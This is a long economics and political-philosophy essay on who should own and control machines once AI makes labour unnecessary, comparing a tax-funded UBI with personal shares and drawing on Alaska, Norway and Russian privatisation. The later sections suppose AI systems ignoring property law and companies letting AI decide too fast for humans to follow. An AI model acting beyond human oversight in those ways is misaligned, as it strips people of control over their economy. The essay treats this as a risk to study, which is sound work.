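If a contract could cover every possible event, the non-owners wouldn't need to control any machines, because they could agree with the owners on what the owners must do and pay in each case. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that such contracts are too costly to write. They define an asset's owner as the person who decides whatever the contract leaves open, and call this power the residual right of control.

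In Grossman and Hart's simplest example, a publisher has a contract with a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run, which the contract doesn't mention, would be profitable. Whoever owns the press can refuse the extra run. The two will probably agree to print, since both can gain, but the printer gets a better price if he owns the press. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties split the gains from the new deal equally, as in Nash's solution, so owning another asset helps only by improving what the owner would have if the talks failed. Control of half the machines helps the 90 non-owners in the same way.

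Hart (2017) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, why a share of profits may not protect an investor. The manager of a coal mine could pay herself a large salary, or keep reinvesting the profits instead of paying dividends. Voting rights would let the investor stop her. The hypothetical public fund with non-voting shares is in a similar position. Its right to 95% of the 10,000 units of profit pays each of 95 people 100 units. But if the five founders paid themselves 8,000 units as salaries, the fund would get 95% of only the remaining 2,000, and each of the 95 people would get 20.

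Debt is safer because the lender can seize the borrower's assets, but Hart shows that this protection is also limited. Suppose the manager owes $80, the mine will earn her $100 if she keeps it, and the investor could get $60 by seizing and selling it. She can offer just over $60 instead of the full $80, and the investor does best to accept. If the mine will be worthless by the time the payment is due, the investor would gain nothing by seizing it, so her promise to pay is worth nothing. For the same reason, workers who can still strike have reason to prefer receiving machines now to a promise of payments later, when they can no longer strike.

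Control of an asset is worth less if only one person can run it. Hart points out that buying a mine would hardly help the buyer if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand an enormous raise. Today, a government that took over an AI company might similarly depend on a few engineers. If AI could do their work, the government would no longer need to bargain with them, so control of the hardware would matter more than it does now.

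Private prisons show how hard it can be to replace control with detailed rules. Hart describes work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on prison contracts, which cover prisoners' food, hygiene, health care and education but leave gaps about the use of force and the quality of guards. A private company can save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards, whereas a government that owns the prison can forbid it. The three economists cite some evidence that private prisons are more violent. Ownership would similarly let a public body respond when an AI company did something harmful that regulators hadn't foreseen. But a government can also change its laws, whereas a party to an ordinary contract can't change the terms alone, so this argument for public ownership is strongest where new rules would come too late.

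### What spreading control might cost

Grossman and Hart developed their theory to explain which firm should own an asset, not to find a fair way to share income. The theory also gives reasons against spreading control. Suppose an owner can spend 60 units on an improvement that raises output by 100. If the improvement works only with the other side's cooperation, it doesn't raise the owner's fallback. The owner then gets only 50 of the extra units, less than the improvement cost, and so doesn't invest. If the owner could use the improvement alone, the fallback would also rise by 100, and the owner would keep the whole gain.

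Giving non-owners control of half the machines could therefore reduce total output, even though the table keeps it fixed at 1,000. Hart gives the example of a mine manager who has ideas for cutting costs. Once a power company buys the mine, her new boss can veto her ideas unless he gets part of the gain, so she has less reason to look for them. How much this matters for AI depends on who makes the improvements. If machines do most of the research, a human owner's lost motivation matters less than whether the owner still pays for it.

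The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a deeper objection: a clever enough contract could make ownership unnecessary. Hart illustrates their scheme with the coal mine. The manager states what it costs her to supply coal, say 10 units, and the power company can accept that figure or challenge it by naming a lower one, say 6. If it challenges, she pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer to supply the coal for 8. She would accept only if her cost were below 8, which would prove that she lied, and the company would then collect her fine. If she refuses, the company pays a fine instead. Both sides can predict this, so she tells the truth and the company never needs to challenge her.

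Hart accepts the logic but knows of no contract that uses such a scheme, and concludes that real people aren't rational enough for the theory to apply. In an AI economy, the scheme would also be harder to enforce. A court may be able to collect fines from a coal mine, but it might not be able to collect them from the owners of AI systems if it depended on their machines for electricity.

### Does a bargain make the division fair?

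Ten people don't deserve 950 units just because they could hold out for them. Rawls (1999) says in *A Theory of Justice* that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Principles of justice are supposed to replace force and cunning, so they can't rank people's claims by how well they can intimidate others.

Rawls's example comes from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who used game theory to divide evenings of playing time between Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist. Matthew prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, which gets him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls adds that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, he could play as often as he liked, and this would count as fair under the theory. He concludes that the theory lacks a morally acceptable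 starting point, and cites Amartya Sen's argument that Nash's solution has a similar defect.

Rawls avoided this problem in a 1958 essay by assuming that people are equal enough in power that nobody can normally dominate the others. That assumption would fail in a society where 10 people controlled every machine and needed nobody else. His later veil of ignorance doesn't need this assumption, because people who don't know whether they are owners can't make the threats an owner could.

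An owner could reply that refusing to share one's own machines isn't a threat. If Nozick is right that the owners are entitled to the machines, the 900 units are theirs, and the others can ask for part of the remaining 100 but not complain about the starting point. If the machines belong to everyone, refusing to share them is extortion. A bargaining model can't show which view is right, because its inputs include what each side would have without a deal but not whether they have a right to it.

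### Gauthier's attempt to make the starting point fair

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) keeps the bargaining approach but looks for a fair starting point. He rejects two candidates. One, from the economist James Buchanan, is what people would have if they never cooperated, which could include the results of theft and violence. The other, from John Harsanyi, is the outcome if both sides carried out their threats. Gauthier instead adapts Nozick's version of Locke's proviso to rule out any advantage gained by making others worse off.

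From that starting point, people bargain by a rule that Gauthier calls minimax relative concession. Each side claims the most it could get, then gives up part of the difference between its claim and its starting point. The best deal makes the largest concession, measured as a fraction of that difference, as small as possible. If each side starts with 200 and there are 1,000 units to divide, each can claim 800, and each concedes half of its possible gain of 600. They get 500 each, as under Nash's rule.

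The result therefore depends mostly on the starting point. Lehning notes in *Right Constraints?* that bargaining carries any unfairness in the starting point into the result. Suppose 90 of the owners' 900 units come from land that the non-owners could otherwise have farmed to produce the same amount. Applying the proviso changes the starting points to 810 for the owners and 90 for the non-owners, and the deal to 860 and 140. Each non-owner then gets about 1.6 units instead of 0.6. But if the owners built all their machines without taking anything others could have used, the proviso changes nothing, and a division of 950 to 50 is fair on this view.

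It is also unclear why the owners would accept the proviso if they only want to do well for themselves. One possible reason is that people coerced into a deal will break it as soon as they can. That gives employers a strong reason to deal fairly with workers they need every day, but a much weaker one to owners whose machines can produce 900 of the 1,000 units without anybody's help.

*Justice as Optimific Bargaining* answers Rawls by treating the disagreement points as rights and choosing them so that both sides have equal bargaining power. In the invented example, guaranteeing each side 450 units would lead to an equal division. This may be a good account of what a fair bargain requires, but the equality comes from the guarantee, which the non-owners still need someone to enforce against the people who run the machines.

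### Writing ownership into the axioms

Nash's axioms refer only to utilities, so they can't distinguish between income from a person's own skill and income from land or machines. The economists Hervé Moulin and John Roemer put this distinction into the axioms in *Public ownership of the external world and private ownership of self* (1989). They accept the libertarian idea that people own themselves, at least to the extent that a more skilled person may benefit from that skill. But they assume that everyone jointly owns the productive assets outside people's bodies.

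Moulin and Roemer's model has two people with different skills who share a technology. They require that the outcome be efficient, that the more skilled person never do worse than the less skilled one, that the less skilled person never lose because the other is skilled, and that better technology never harm either of them. Only one solution satisfies these rules across a wide range of technologies, and it gives both people equal welfare. Moulin and Roemer call this somewhat surprising, since they had allowed the skilled person to benefit from skill.

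The result is a strong reply to libertarians who think that self-ownership must lead to very unequal incomes. But it assumes, rather than shows, that productive assets should belong to everyone. If an axiom instead guaranteed private owners whatever their machines could produce alone, the 10 owners would get at least 900 of the 1,000 units. Transformative AI would make this choice of axiom matter even more, because skills would earn little.

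Equality also depends on the range of technologies the rules must cover. If they only have to cover technologies with increasing returns, where doubling all inputs more than doubles output, the axioms allow some inequality but still limit it. AI software fits this description better than the hardware that Growiec and colleagues expect to earn most of the income.

In *Public Ownership*, Moulin and Roemer express public ownership as a set of conditions on what people receive, not on who controls the assets. They observe that we know fairly well what rights a private owner has, but not what rights the public gets by owning something together. The conditions they suggest include an equal division of the benefits from public assets and a gain for everyone when those assets improve. A reliable tax and UBI could meet both conditions even if 10 people controlled every machine.

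## Testing whether control changes the ranking

Rankings based on income have so far assumed that a tax and UBI would pay out reliably. Who controls capital could change these rankings by affecting whether the payments last, who shapes politics, or what people use the machines for.

The running example is a simple test of whether control changes the ranking. Maximin on incomes ranks HIGH delivered by a tax and UBI above MIDDLE delivered by personal shares, because the lowest income is 5.6 units under HIGH and 5 under MIDDLE. But HIGH delivered this way leaves every machine with the 10 owners.

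### Why promises need power behind them

Elites have often created democracies themselves, even though majority rule costs them money. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to a commitment problem. People in power can't bind themselves to a promise while they keep the power to break it. In a war or a depression, citizens may be able to threaten a revolution. The elite could offer to share its income, but it could stop paying once the crisis passes, and citizens who foresee this may revolt anyway. Giving them the vote is harder to undo, so it can prevent a revolution when an offer of money would not.

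Acemoglu's lecture notes *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026) set out the model behind this argument. The elite receives a fraction *θ* of all income, and a revolution would succeed but permanently destroy a fraction *μ* of the economy. Citizens get 1 − *θ* of the original income if they accept the elite's rule without any sharing, and 1 − *μ* if they revolt, so they gain from a revolution only if *θ* is greater than *μ*. Each year, there is a probability *q* that citizens can organise a revolution. In years when they can't, the elite is safe and shares nothing.

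A payment that the elite promises during a crisis is therefore worth much less than its stated amount. If *T* is the yearly payment, and *β* is how much next year's income counts relative to this year's, the promise is worth as much as a secure payment of [1 − *β*(1 − *q*)]*T* a year. Suppose, for example, that the owners promise each non-owner 5 units a year and *β* is 0.96. If an uprising is possible every other year on average, the promise is worth 2.6 units a year. If it is possible one year in ten, the promise is worth 0.68. If it will never be possible again, the promise is worth 0.2, because the owners will pay once and then stop. Giving the non-owners the power to set taxes would make the promise worth the full 5.

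Citizens can do somewhat better by threatening to revolt at their next opportunity if the elite breaks its promise. The elite may then keep paying in quiet years, but no more than it would give up to avoid that revolt. If citizens will never have another opportunity, the elite has no reason to pay in quiet years.

Transformative AI could weaken the non-owners in several ways in this model. Surveillance might reduce how often uprisings are possible. Robotic police might make repression cheap enough that the elite has no need to pay people or share power. Owners might also be able to lock their machines remotely, so that rebels would capture nothing that worked. Then *μ* would be close to 1, and non-owners would rarely gain from a revolution.

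The evidence for the theory is incomplete. Acemoglu notes that most countries in 19th-century Europe and 20th-century Latin America became democratic during social unrest, but adds that much work remains. Other economists argue that elites widened the vote because patronage had become expensive, or because they profited from an educated workforce. After automation, elites might still want to avoid the cost of patronage, but they probably wouldn't still have an interest in educated workers.

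The commitment problem also affects owners. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, pointed out that reformers can't credibly promise to compensate an elite after it gives up power. Owners might therefore refuse to trade their machines for a pension, however generous, and a government that wanted to buy them out might have to pay up front.

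### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Governments now depend on citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats its people reduces its revenue. As AI takes over these roles, governments lose reasons to look after citizens, even if elections continue.

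On this view, a UBI provides income but worsens the imbalance of power between citizens and the state. Citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for their income, which would give it economic leverage over them. A sovereign wealth fund has the same drawback. Personal shares reduce the dependence but don't end it, because shareholders still need the state's courts to protect their property.

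Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument from the history of countries rich in oil and minerals. They think governments and companies invest in people because people generate taxes and profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. Governments that live on oil need their citizens' taxes less, and many have neglected their citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil states still need some workers and know the oil will eventually run out.

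They also expect competition between countries to make sharing harder. A government that taxes its AI companies to fund a UBI could fall behind one that lets them reinvest everything. In the past, technology has changed which societies can compete. Bronze was scarce, so small groups of warriors could dominate a battlefield, but iron let states arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated.

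Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that resource wealth doesn't determine how a government treats people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had a long-serving autocrat. Yet between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom they cite, found that threats of revolt had pushed rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and use drones to stop it.

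Norway is the other exception, which Drago and Laine credit to the strong democracy it had before it found oil. They also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. These cases support a narrower claim than the one Drago and Laine begin with. They suggest that payments are fragile where citizens had little power before the money arrived, but not that an established democracy will abandon its citizens.

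*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters a great deal for predicting whether disempowerment will happen, but less for choosing between a UBI and shares in an economy that already has transformative AI.

### Can payments last without workers' power?

In reply to such warnings, Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support people who don't work, and explain how this support can sustain itself without requiring the recipients to work. If one rich person evades tax, the others in effect punish him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. The others keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped.

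The explanation works better for one tax evader than for all the owners at once. If the 10 owners in the running example agreed to support a lower tax rate, none of them would be cheating, and the courts would enforce the new rate as they had the old one if it passed. The other 90 people would have to stop them by voting, so the safety of the payments depends on the safety of the elections.

Trammell and Patel question whether political power has to come from labour. People can have power because they are needed for production, but also because they can destroy things. AI might give many more people the ability to destroy, for example by helping them make biological weapons. Trammell and Patel don't want anyone to blackmail the rich with a virus, but they think a society could deliberately give people enough power to demand a say in its laws. They compare this to people having to go to the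 gym to stay fit once machines took over physical work.

The comparison shows that power could have a new source, but it doesn't identify a safe one. Threatening to release a virus would be a poor way for pensioners to protect their pensions, because the virus would endanger them too. A device that shuts down one's own machines is more precise, but someone has to install it before the owners are able to refuse.

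Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because a society won't need high rewards to encourage hard work and voters tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. They are more pessimistic than Drago and Laine about keeping workers necessary. Drago and Laine would develop AI that helps people instead of replacing them, but Trammell and Patel think rising wages would only make replacement more profitable.

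The warnings make a convincing case that people who can no longer strike, fight or refuse to pay taxes have fewer ways to stop a government or a group of owners from cutting their income. The replies are also convincing that a cut is not inevitable, but neither side offers a way to estimate how likely one is.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also supports shares less than it first seems to. Their remedy for an unreliable promise is the vote, which people living on a UBI in a democracy already have. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) adds constitutional social rights, and a constitution could guarantee a UBI. Shares, votes and constitutional rights all depend on someone enforcing the law. If shares are safer than a UBI, it must be for the practical reasons that they are harder to cancel and their dividends reach people wherever a company moves.

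Companies could move quickly in an automated economy. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5% a year and investors put all their new investment in a low-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as a high-tax country that started with the same amount after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes no more than a year.

### How the odds of survival change the ranking

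Suppose the tax and UBI have an 80% chance of surviving each decade and personal shares have a 95% chance. Suppose also that people who lose their payments or shares get nothing afterwards. The expected income in any decade is the payment multiplied by the chance that it has survived until then.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Income while it lasts | Chance of surviving each decade | Expected income in the first decade | Expected income in the fifth decade |
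|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH by tax and UBI | 5.6 | 0.80 | 4.48 | 1.84 |
| MIDDLE by personal shares that people keep | 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 | 3.87 |
| MIDDLE by personal shares that people can sell | 5 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.19 |

Shares that people keep beat the UBI from the first decade, and by the fifth they are worth more than twice as much. The difference is even clearer for someone who cares only that each person has at least 5 units, because the chance of still having that much in the fifth decade is 77% with shares and 33% with the UBI.

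The UBI ranks above shares again if its chance of surviving each decade exceeds about 93%. A survival rate of 80% a decade means a 2.2% risk of failure each year, and 93% means about 0.7%. Nobody can forecast politics that precisely 50 years ahead, so the calculation can't establish that shares are better. It does show that a moderate difference in risk matters more than the 0.6-unit gap between the two incomes.

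Risk affects the ranking only if it differs between the two arrangements. For the fifth decade, the UBI ranks higher if its survival rate is at least 97.8% of the shares' rate, whatever the two rates are. A disaster that would end both arrangements, such as AI systems ignoring human property law, lowers both expected incomes by the same proportion, so it can't change which is higher. The case for shares therefore depends on dangers that threaten a UBI more than they threaten shares.

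Letting people sell their shares can reverse the result. If sales reduce the shares' survival rate to 75%, their expected income in the fifth decade falls below the UBI's. This comparison leaves out what sellers received for their shares, so it exaggerates the loss for those who spent the money well. The concern is fair for sellers' children, who would inherit neither shares nor a chance to earn wages. Growiec and colleagues would forbid all transfers. Trammell and Patel suggest a milder rule that limits how much of their assets people may spend.

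A government could also make the UBI safer without giving anyone shares. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal that would require companies to buy state permits before building computers or robots, with the revenue funding a citizens' dividend. Because companies would pay before they had the machines, the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on later profits. The state would also gain some control, since it could refuse to issue more permits. But private owners would keep the machines they had already built, so the dividend would still depend on a government willing to confront them.

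### Who shapes politics?

Owners can influence politics without taking away anyone's right to vote. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) distinguishes power that comes from political institutions from power that people acquire in other ways. In the version of the model in Acemoglu's notes, each member of an elite decides how much to spend on activities such as lobbying. When the country becomes democratic, the elite's members spend just enough more to cancel the citizens' new advantage, so they get their preferred economic policy as often as before.

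This result holds only if nothing stops the elite from spending more. If laws make money less effective in a democracy, the elite wins less often. The model therefore gives a reason to limit political spending however a society shares its income.

In the model, a smaller elite also wins more often, because each member keeps more of the benefit. Suppose a change in the law would be worth 100 units to the owners as a group and would cost 5 units to pass. With 10 equal owners, each would gain 10 units, so any one of them would pay the whole cost. With 100, each would gain only 1 unit, so none of them would pay it alone.

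Shares don't obviously protect democracy better than a UBI when incomes are the same. Under MIDDLE, each original owner has 55 units with either arrangement, and so has the same amount to spend on lobbying. Each would also gain the same 45 units by ending the sharing, whether by repealing the tax or by taking back everyone's shares. If shares do protect democracy better, the reason must be something other than the owners' money. One possible reason is that taking back the shares may be harder than repealing a tax. Another is that people who direct every machine can use them for political ends, for instance by denying computing power to a party they dislike.

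In the test case, even money counts in favour of the UBI, because each owner has only 19.6 units a year under HIGH, compared with 55 under MIDDLE. Moving to MIDDLE by shares would make the owners much richer and, if all the machines belonged to one company, leave them with 55% of the votes. Delivering HIGH by shares would leave them with 19.6 units each and only 28% of the votes, so a society that can do that doesn't have to choose between income and control.

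### Who decides what the machines do?

People influence what an economy makes by buying things. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American output. If everyone in the running example spends their whole income, the 90 non-owners direct 72% of output under HIGH and 45% under MIDDLE. For ordinary goods such as food and clothes, the larger cash payment therefore gives them more influence than the smaller dividend, regardless of who owns the machines.

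Spending gives people less influence over company decisions that affect non-customers, such as whether to build autonomous weapons or where to put a power station. Laws and shareholder votes can both settle these matters. Which works better depends on how quickly a legislature can respond and whether owners can weaken its rules.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably while more and more of the economy serves ends that no human chose. Factories might mostly build computers for other machines, and almost all growth might go to calculations that people can't understand. Drago and Laine add that rich owners might pursue projects such as colonising Mars. A UBI could lead to this outcome even if nobody cut the payments. If output grew a hundredfold while the payments stayed the same, non-owners' spending would direct less than 1% of output under either option.

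Even comfort isn't guaranteed, because AI companies could outbid people for land and energy. If the price of everything people need doubled, 5.6 units would buy only what 2.8 buy now. Dividends from a broad set of shares that included land and energy would rise with those prices, as would a UBI linked to all capital income, so how payments grow matters more here than who votes.

Shareholders may also have less control than their voting rights imply. Competition could push companies to let AI make decisions too quickly for humans to follow, and companies that insisted on careful supervision might lose business. Spreading the votes among 100 people wouldn't help if none of them understood what they were voting on. Rules that slowed some decisions, or required explanations that people could check, might do more for human control than granting more shares.

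### What spreading ownership costs

Large investors often earn higher returns than small ones because they can hire better managers and buy into private companies. Piketty found that America's largest university endowments earned especially high returns between 1980 and 2010. Trammell and Patel conclude that where such economies of scale exist, concentrated ownership is efficient. If contracts were free and perfectly reliable, people would hand their capital to a few large investors and take a share of the returns.

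Spreading capital among everyone therefore reduces output. Trammell and Patel say that concern about power is presumably the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy. Without that concern, they say, a society might as well let the state own everything and share the income equally. They note that this wouldn't require central planning, because AI managers could still compete and respond to prices.

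The survival calculation shows roughly how much output would be worth losing to spread ownership. If spreading ownership cut each non-owner's dividend from 5 units to 4, expected income from shares in the fifth decade would be 3.10, still well above the UBI's 1.84. Slower growth would do more damage. If dividends grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the UBI, the shares' advantage would disappear after 50 years.

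Pooling small holdings in a few funds would recover much of the lost return, but the fund managers would cast the votes. A society could avoid this by letting the managers choose the investments and the members vote. Trammell and Patel also suggest making it easier for banks to invest small savers' deposits, and encouraging fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. These measures would help small investors keep up without taking anything from the large ones, but they would not help people who own no shares.

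### Could people buy control with cash?

A government that gives people shares instead of cash decides for them how to use the money, as it does with food stamps. Trammell and Ho note that people with a UBI could buy voting shares or a family farm, or buy neither and trust that the next payment will arrive. Someone with a large medical bill may have good reason to prefer cash.

In the running example, the non-owners could afford considerable control over the machines. Under HIGH by tax, the owners receive 140 of the machines' 700 units after an 80% tax. If investors want a 5% return, the machines are worth 2,800 units in total. If each of the 90 non-owners saved 1 of their 5.6 units every year, they could buy half the machines in about 16 years, provided the price stayed the same and the owners would sell.

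The owners might refuse to sell the shares they need to keep their majority. The plan also depends on the payments it is meant to protect. If the UBI has an 80% chance of surviving each decade, it has only a 70% chance of lasting 16 years. And each person can reasonably leave the saving to others, because one buyer's half a percent almost never decides who has a majority, and someone who buys nothing gets the same protection if everybody else buys. All 90 might therefore want shared control without any of them paying for it.

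Trammell and Ho compare widespread ownership of machines to widespread gun ownership, which America's founders argued protects neighbours as well as gun owners. If widespread ownership of machines protects everyone, there is a good case for governments to provide it directly, as they provide defence. The case is much weaker if shares protect only their holders, who can then weigh that benefit against their other needs. The state might also be the only buyer able to get some kinds of control. A small shareholder can't make a company fit its data centres with emergency switches, but a government could require them everywhere.

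### When can a ranking leave control out?

If the arrangement with the best incomes also spreads control most widely, control can't change which arrangement comes first. Otherwise, ranking by income alone is safe only if the answer to every question below is yes.

1. Does the principle value control only for its effects? Rawls and republicans would say no, so for them control counts even if the payments are perfectly secure.
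2. Are the payments about equally likely to last under each arrangement? In the running example, a gap of just over two percentage points a decade is enough to reverse the ranking after 50 years.
3. Could the recipients resist a cut without going on strike? They might rely on independent courts, or on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders.
4. Do laws stop owners from using their machines to influence elections or put pressure on governments?
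5. Can people settle the most important uses of the machines through their spending and their laws?
6. Could the society still spread control later if one of the other answers changed? Once owners no longer need anyone's work, the people who want shares may have little left to bargain with, so a society that is unsure about this should decide while they still do.

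## Checking the ranking against past funds and share distributions

Sanders cited Norway and Alaska as precedents for his AI fund (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). Both have shared resource income for decades, and other countries have tried handing out shares equally. Their records are the best evidence we have on whether payments last and whether ownership stays spread out. But most people in all these places lived mainly on wages, so the records can't show what happens to people whose work nobody needs.

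### Alaska: a cash payment that survived but shrank

In 1976, Alaskan voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but can't spend it without another amendment. Residents have received a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings since 1982.

The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) gives the formula for the dividend. The state takes 21% of the fund's total net income over the past five years and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $5 billion in each of those years and 625,000 people qualified, each would get $4,200.

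Alaska set its dividend by formula until 2015. By then, falling oil prices had left the state with a large deficit. In 2016 the legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it, and each person received $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued. The court ruled that the constitution protects the fund's principal but does not set aside its income for dividends, so the legislature must approve the money each year and the governor can veto it.

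The formula is still law, but legislators no longer follow it. Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017) reported a payment of $1,100 that year, when the formula would have given more than $2,300. By 2025 the gap was much wider. Fortune (2025) reported a payment of $1,000, against about $3,800 under the formula. In April 2026 the state House cut the proposed dividend from roughly $3,800 to $1,500 (KMXT, 2026). The final deal was $1,000 plus $200 of energy relief (Miami Herald, *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*).

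The dividend's popularity has at least kept the programme alive. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* lists a payment in every year from 1982 to 2024, for a total of $31.3 billion. Politicians also compete to promise more. In *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, Persily (2026) complains that candidates promise dividends every election summer. Chilkat Valley News notes that legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The 2022 payment was $3,284, compared with $1,114 in 2021 and $1,312 in 2023.

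The dividend's popularity didn't protect its amount, though. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising full dividends, but legislators still paid less. The dividend competes with schools and roads for the same money, because the fund now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations and Alaska has no personal income tax. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 costs a family of four $4,000, whether rich or poor. An income tax that raised the same amount would cost rich families more, so they have a reason to prefer the cut.

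This history is worrying for a UBI because the cuts happened without anyone overthrowing a democracy or losing the vote. It also suggests that payments could shrink, whereas the survival calculation assumed they either continued in full or stopped. If a payment of 5.6 units were cut by the same proportion as Alaska's had been by 2025, relative to its formula, each non-owner would get about 1.5 units. People who lived entirely on the dividend would presumably fight harder for it than Alaskans with jobs have, but they would also lose much more if they failed.

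Some politicians would end the dividend. Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* that Walker, running for governor again in 2026, proposed a final payment of $10,000. Someone who expected $1,000 a year forever and discounted future money at 5% a year would value those payments at $20,000. The offer would therefore appeal mainly to people who need cash now or expect further cuts, and children born later would get nothing.

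Alaska's constitution thus protects the public's capital better than the income it earns. A simple majority of legislators can spend the fund's accumulated earnings, as the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource* explains. Dunleavy has proposed guaranteeing the dividend in the constitution. That would make the dividend harder to cut but would not give Alaskans a say over the fund's investments or the oil fields.

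### Norway: a large fund with little control

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. It pays no personal dividends. Under a 2001 rule, the government may spend the fund's expected real return on average over time, and can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. The government first estimated that return at 4% and has put it at 3% since 2017. A 3% return is over $10,000 per person a year for public services and other spending.

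Norway's rule is a political commitment that no court enforces, yet it has held up better than Alaska's formula, which is written into law. One likely reason is that Norway kept its high taxes on wages and consumption, so the fund supplies only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. In an economy without wages to tax, the government would depend more on its fund, as Alaska's does. If the fund had to pay for both public services and cash dividends, a legislature short of money could always cut the dividends.

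Norway's fund owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares by value, spread across thousands of foreign companies. Its rules cap its holding at 10% of the votes in any listed company, except property companies. It votes at nearly every shareholder meeting and publishes its decisions beforehand, but it usually has too few votes to change the result. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but shareholders approved it with more than 75% of the vote.

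The fund can also refuse to own a company. It excludes tobacco producers and makers of certain weapons, and an ethics council recommends excluding companies involved in serious harm. But in November 2025 the Norwegian parliament paused new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Ministers worried that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, which had supplied much of its return. An elected parliament gave up some of the fund's influence to protect its income. Selling would not have given Norwegians control over those companies anyway, since someone else would have bought the shares.

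Norway controls its own oil without using its fund. The state licenses the fields, taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns two thirds of Equinor, the main producer. The fund invests the proceeds abroad, partly so that Norway doesn't depend on oil. An AI fund like the one Sanders proposes would instead concentrate the public's wealth in the industry it was meant to control. Cameron objects that this would expose a large part of the government's finances to a few companies. Norway avoids that risk by giving up nearly all control over the companies it invests in. To get both steady income and control, a fund would have to split its money between a broad portfolio and large stakes in a few AI companies.

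### Does oil wealth keep autocrats in power?

Drago and Laine's fear that governments will neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need rests partly on a long-disputed claim about oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil revenue let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces. People who pay little tax may also demand less say over government spending.

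Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil exporters differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. So they followed each country over time, using records going back as far as 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that such a long record hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries and collected the profit themselves, and oil helped autocrats stay in power only after that.

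If Andersen and Ross are right, the effects of oil depend on who receives the income from it, and public ownership can be dangerous where the public doesn't control the state. This counts against putting AI income in a government fund in an autocracy. It also gives some support to personal shares, which send the income directly to citizens, although an autocrat could seize the shares too.

The political scientist Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can help democracy. Where private wealth is very unequal, the rich may fear that voters will tax it. Oil money lets a government pay for services without taxing the rich, so they have less reason to support a coup. This depends on the rich owning something other than the oil. In an AI economy with private owners, the machines would be the main form of private wealth and the main thing to tax, so owners would have more reason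 to fear elections. Dunning's argument would be more reassuring if the state already owned the machines.

### How equal shares ended up in few hands

Russia and Czechoslovakia tried something close to UBC in the 1990s, when they issued citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. In Russia, every citizen, including children, could get a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a small fee and sell it at once. Very high inflation was destroying people's savings, and many sold.

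Under the option that most Russian companies chose, their managers and workers could buy 51% of the shares on favourable terms before outsiders could bid. Managers then bought shares from workers, and often kept the shareholder register themselves. An outsider with a few shares could do little if a manager sold the company's oil cheaply to a firm of his own. The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised on the programme, calculated that at voucher prices, all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion. Political turmoil partly explains the low price, but buyers also had good reason to doubt that any profit would reach them. Hart's warning about investors who have a share of the profits but can't stop the manager from taking them applied to outside shareholders across Russia.

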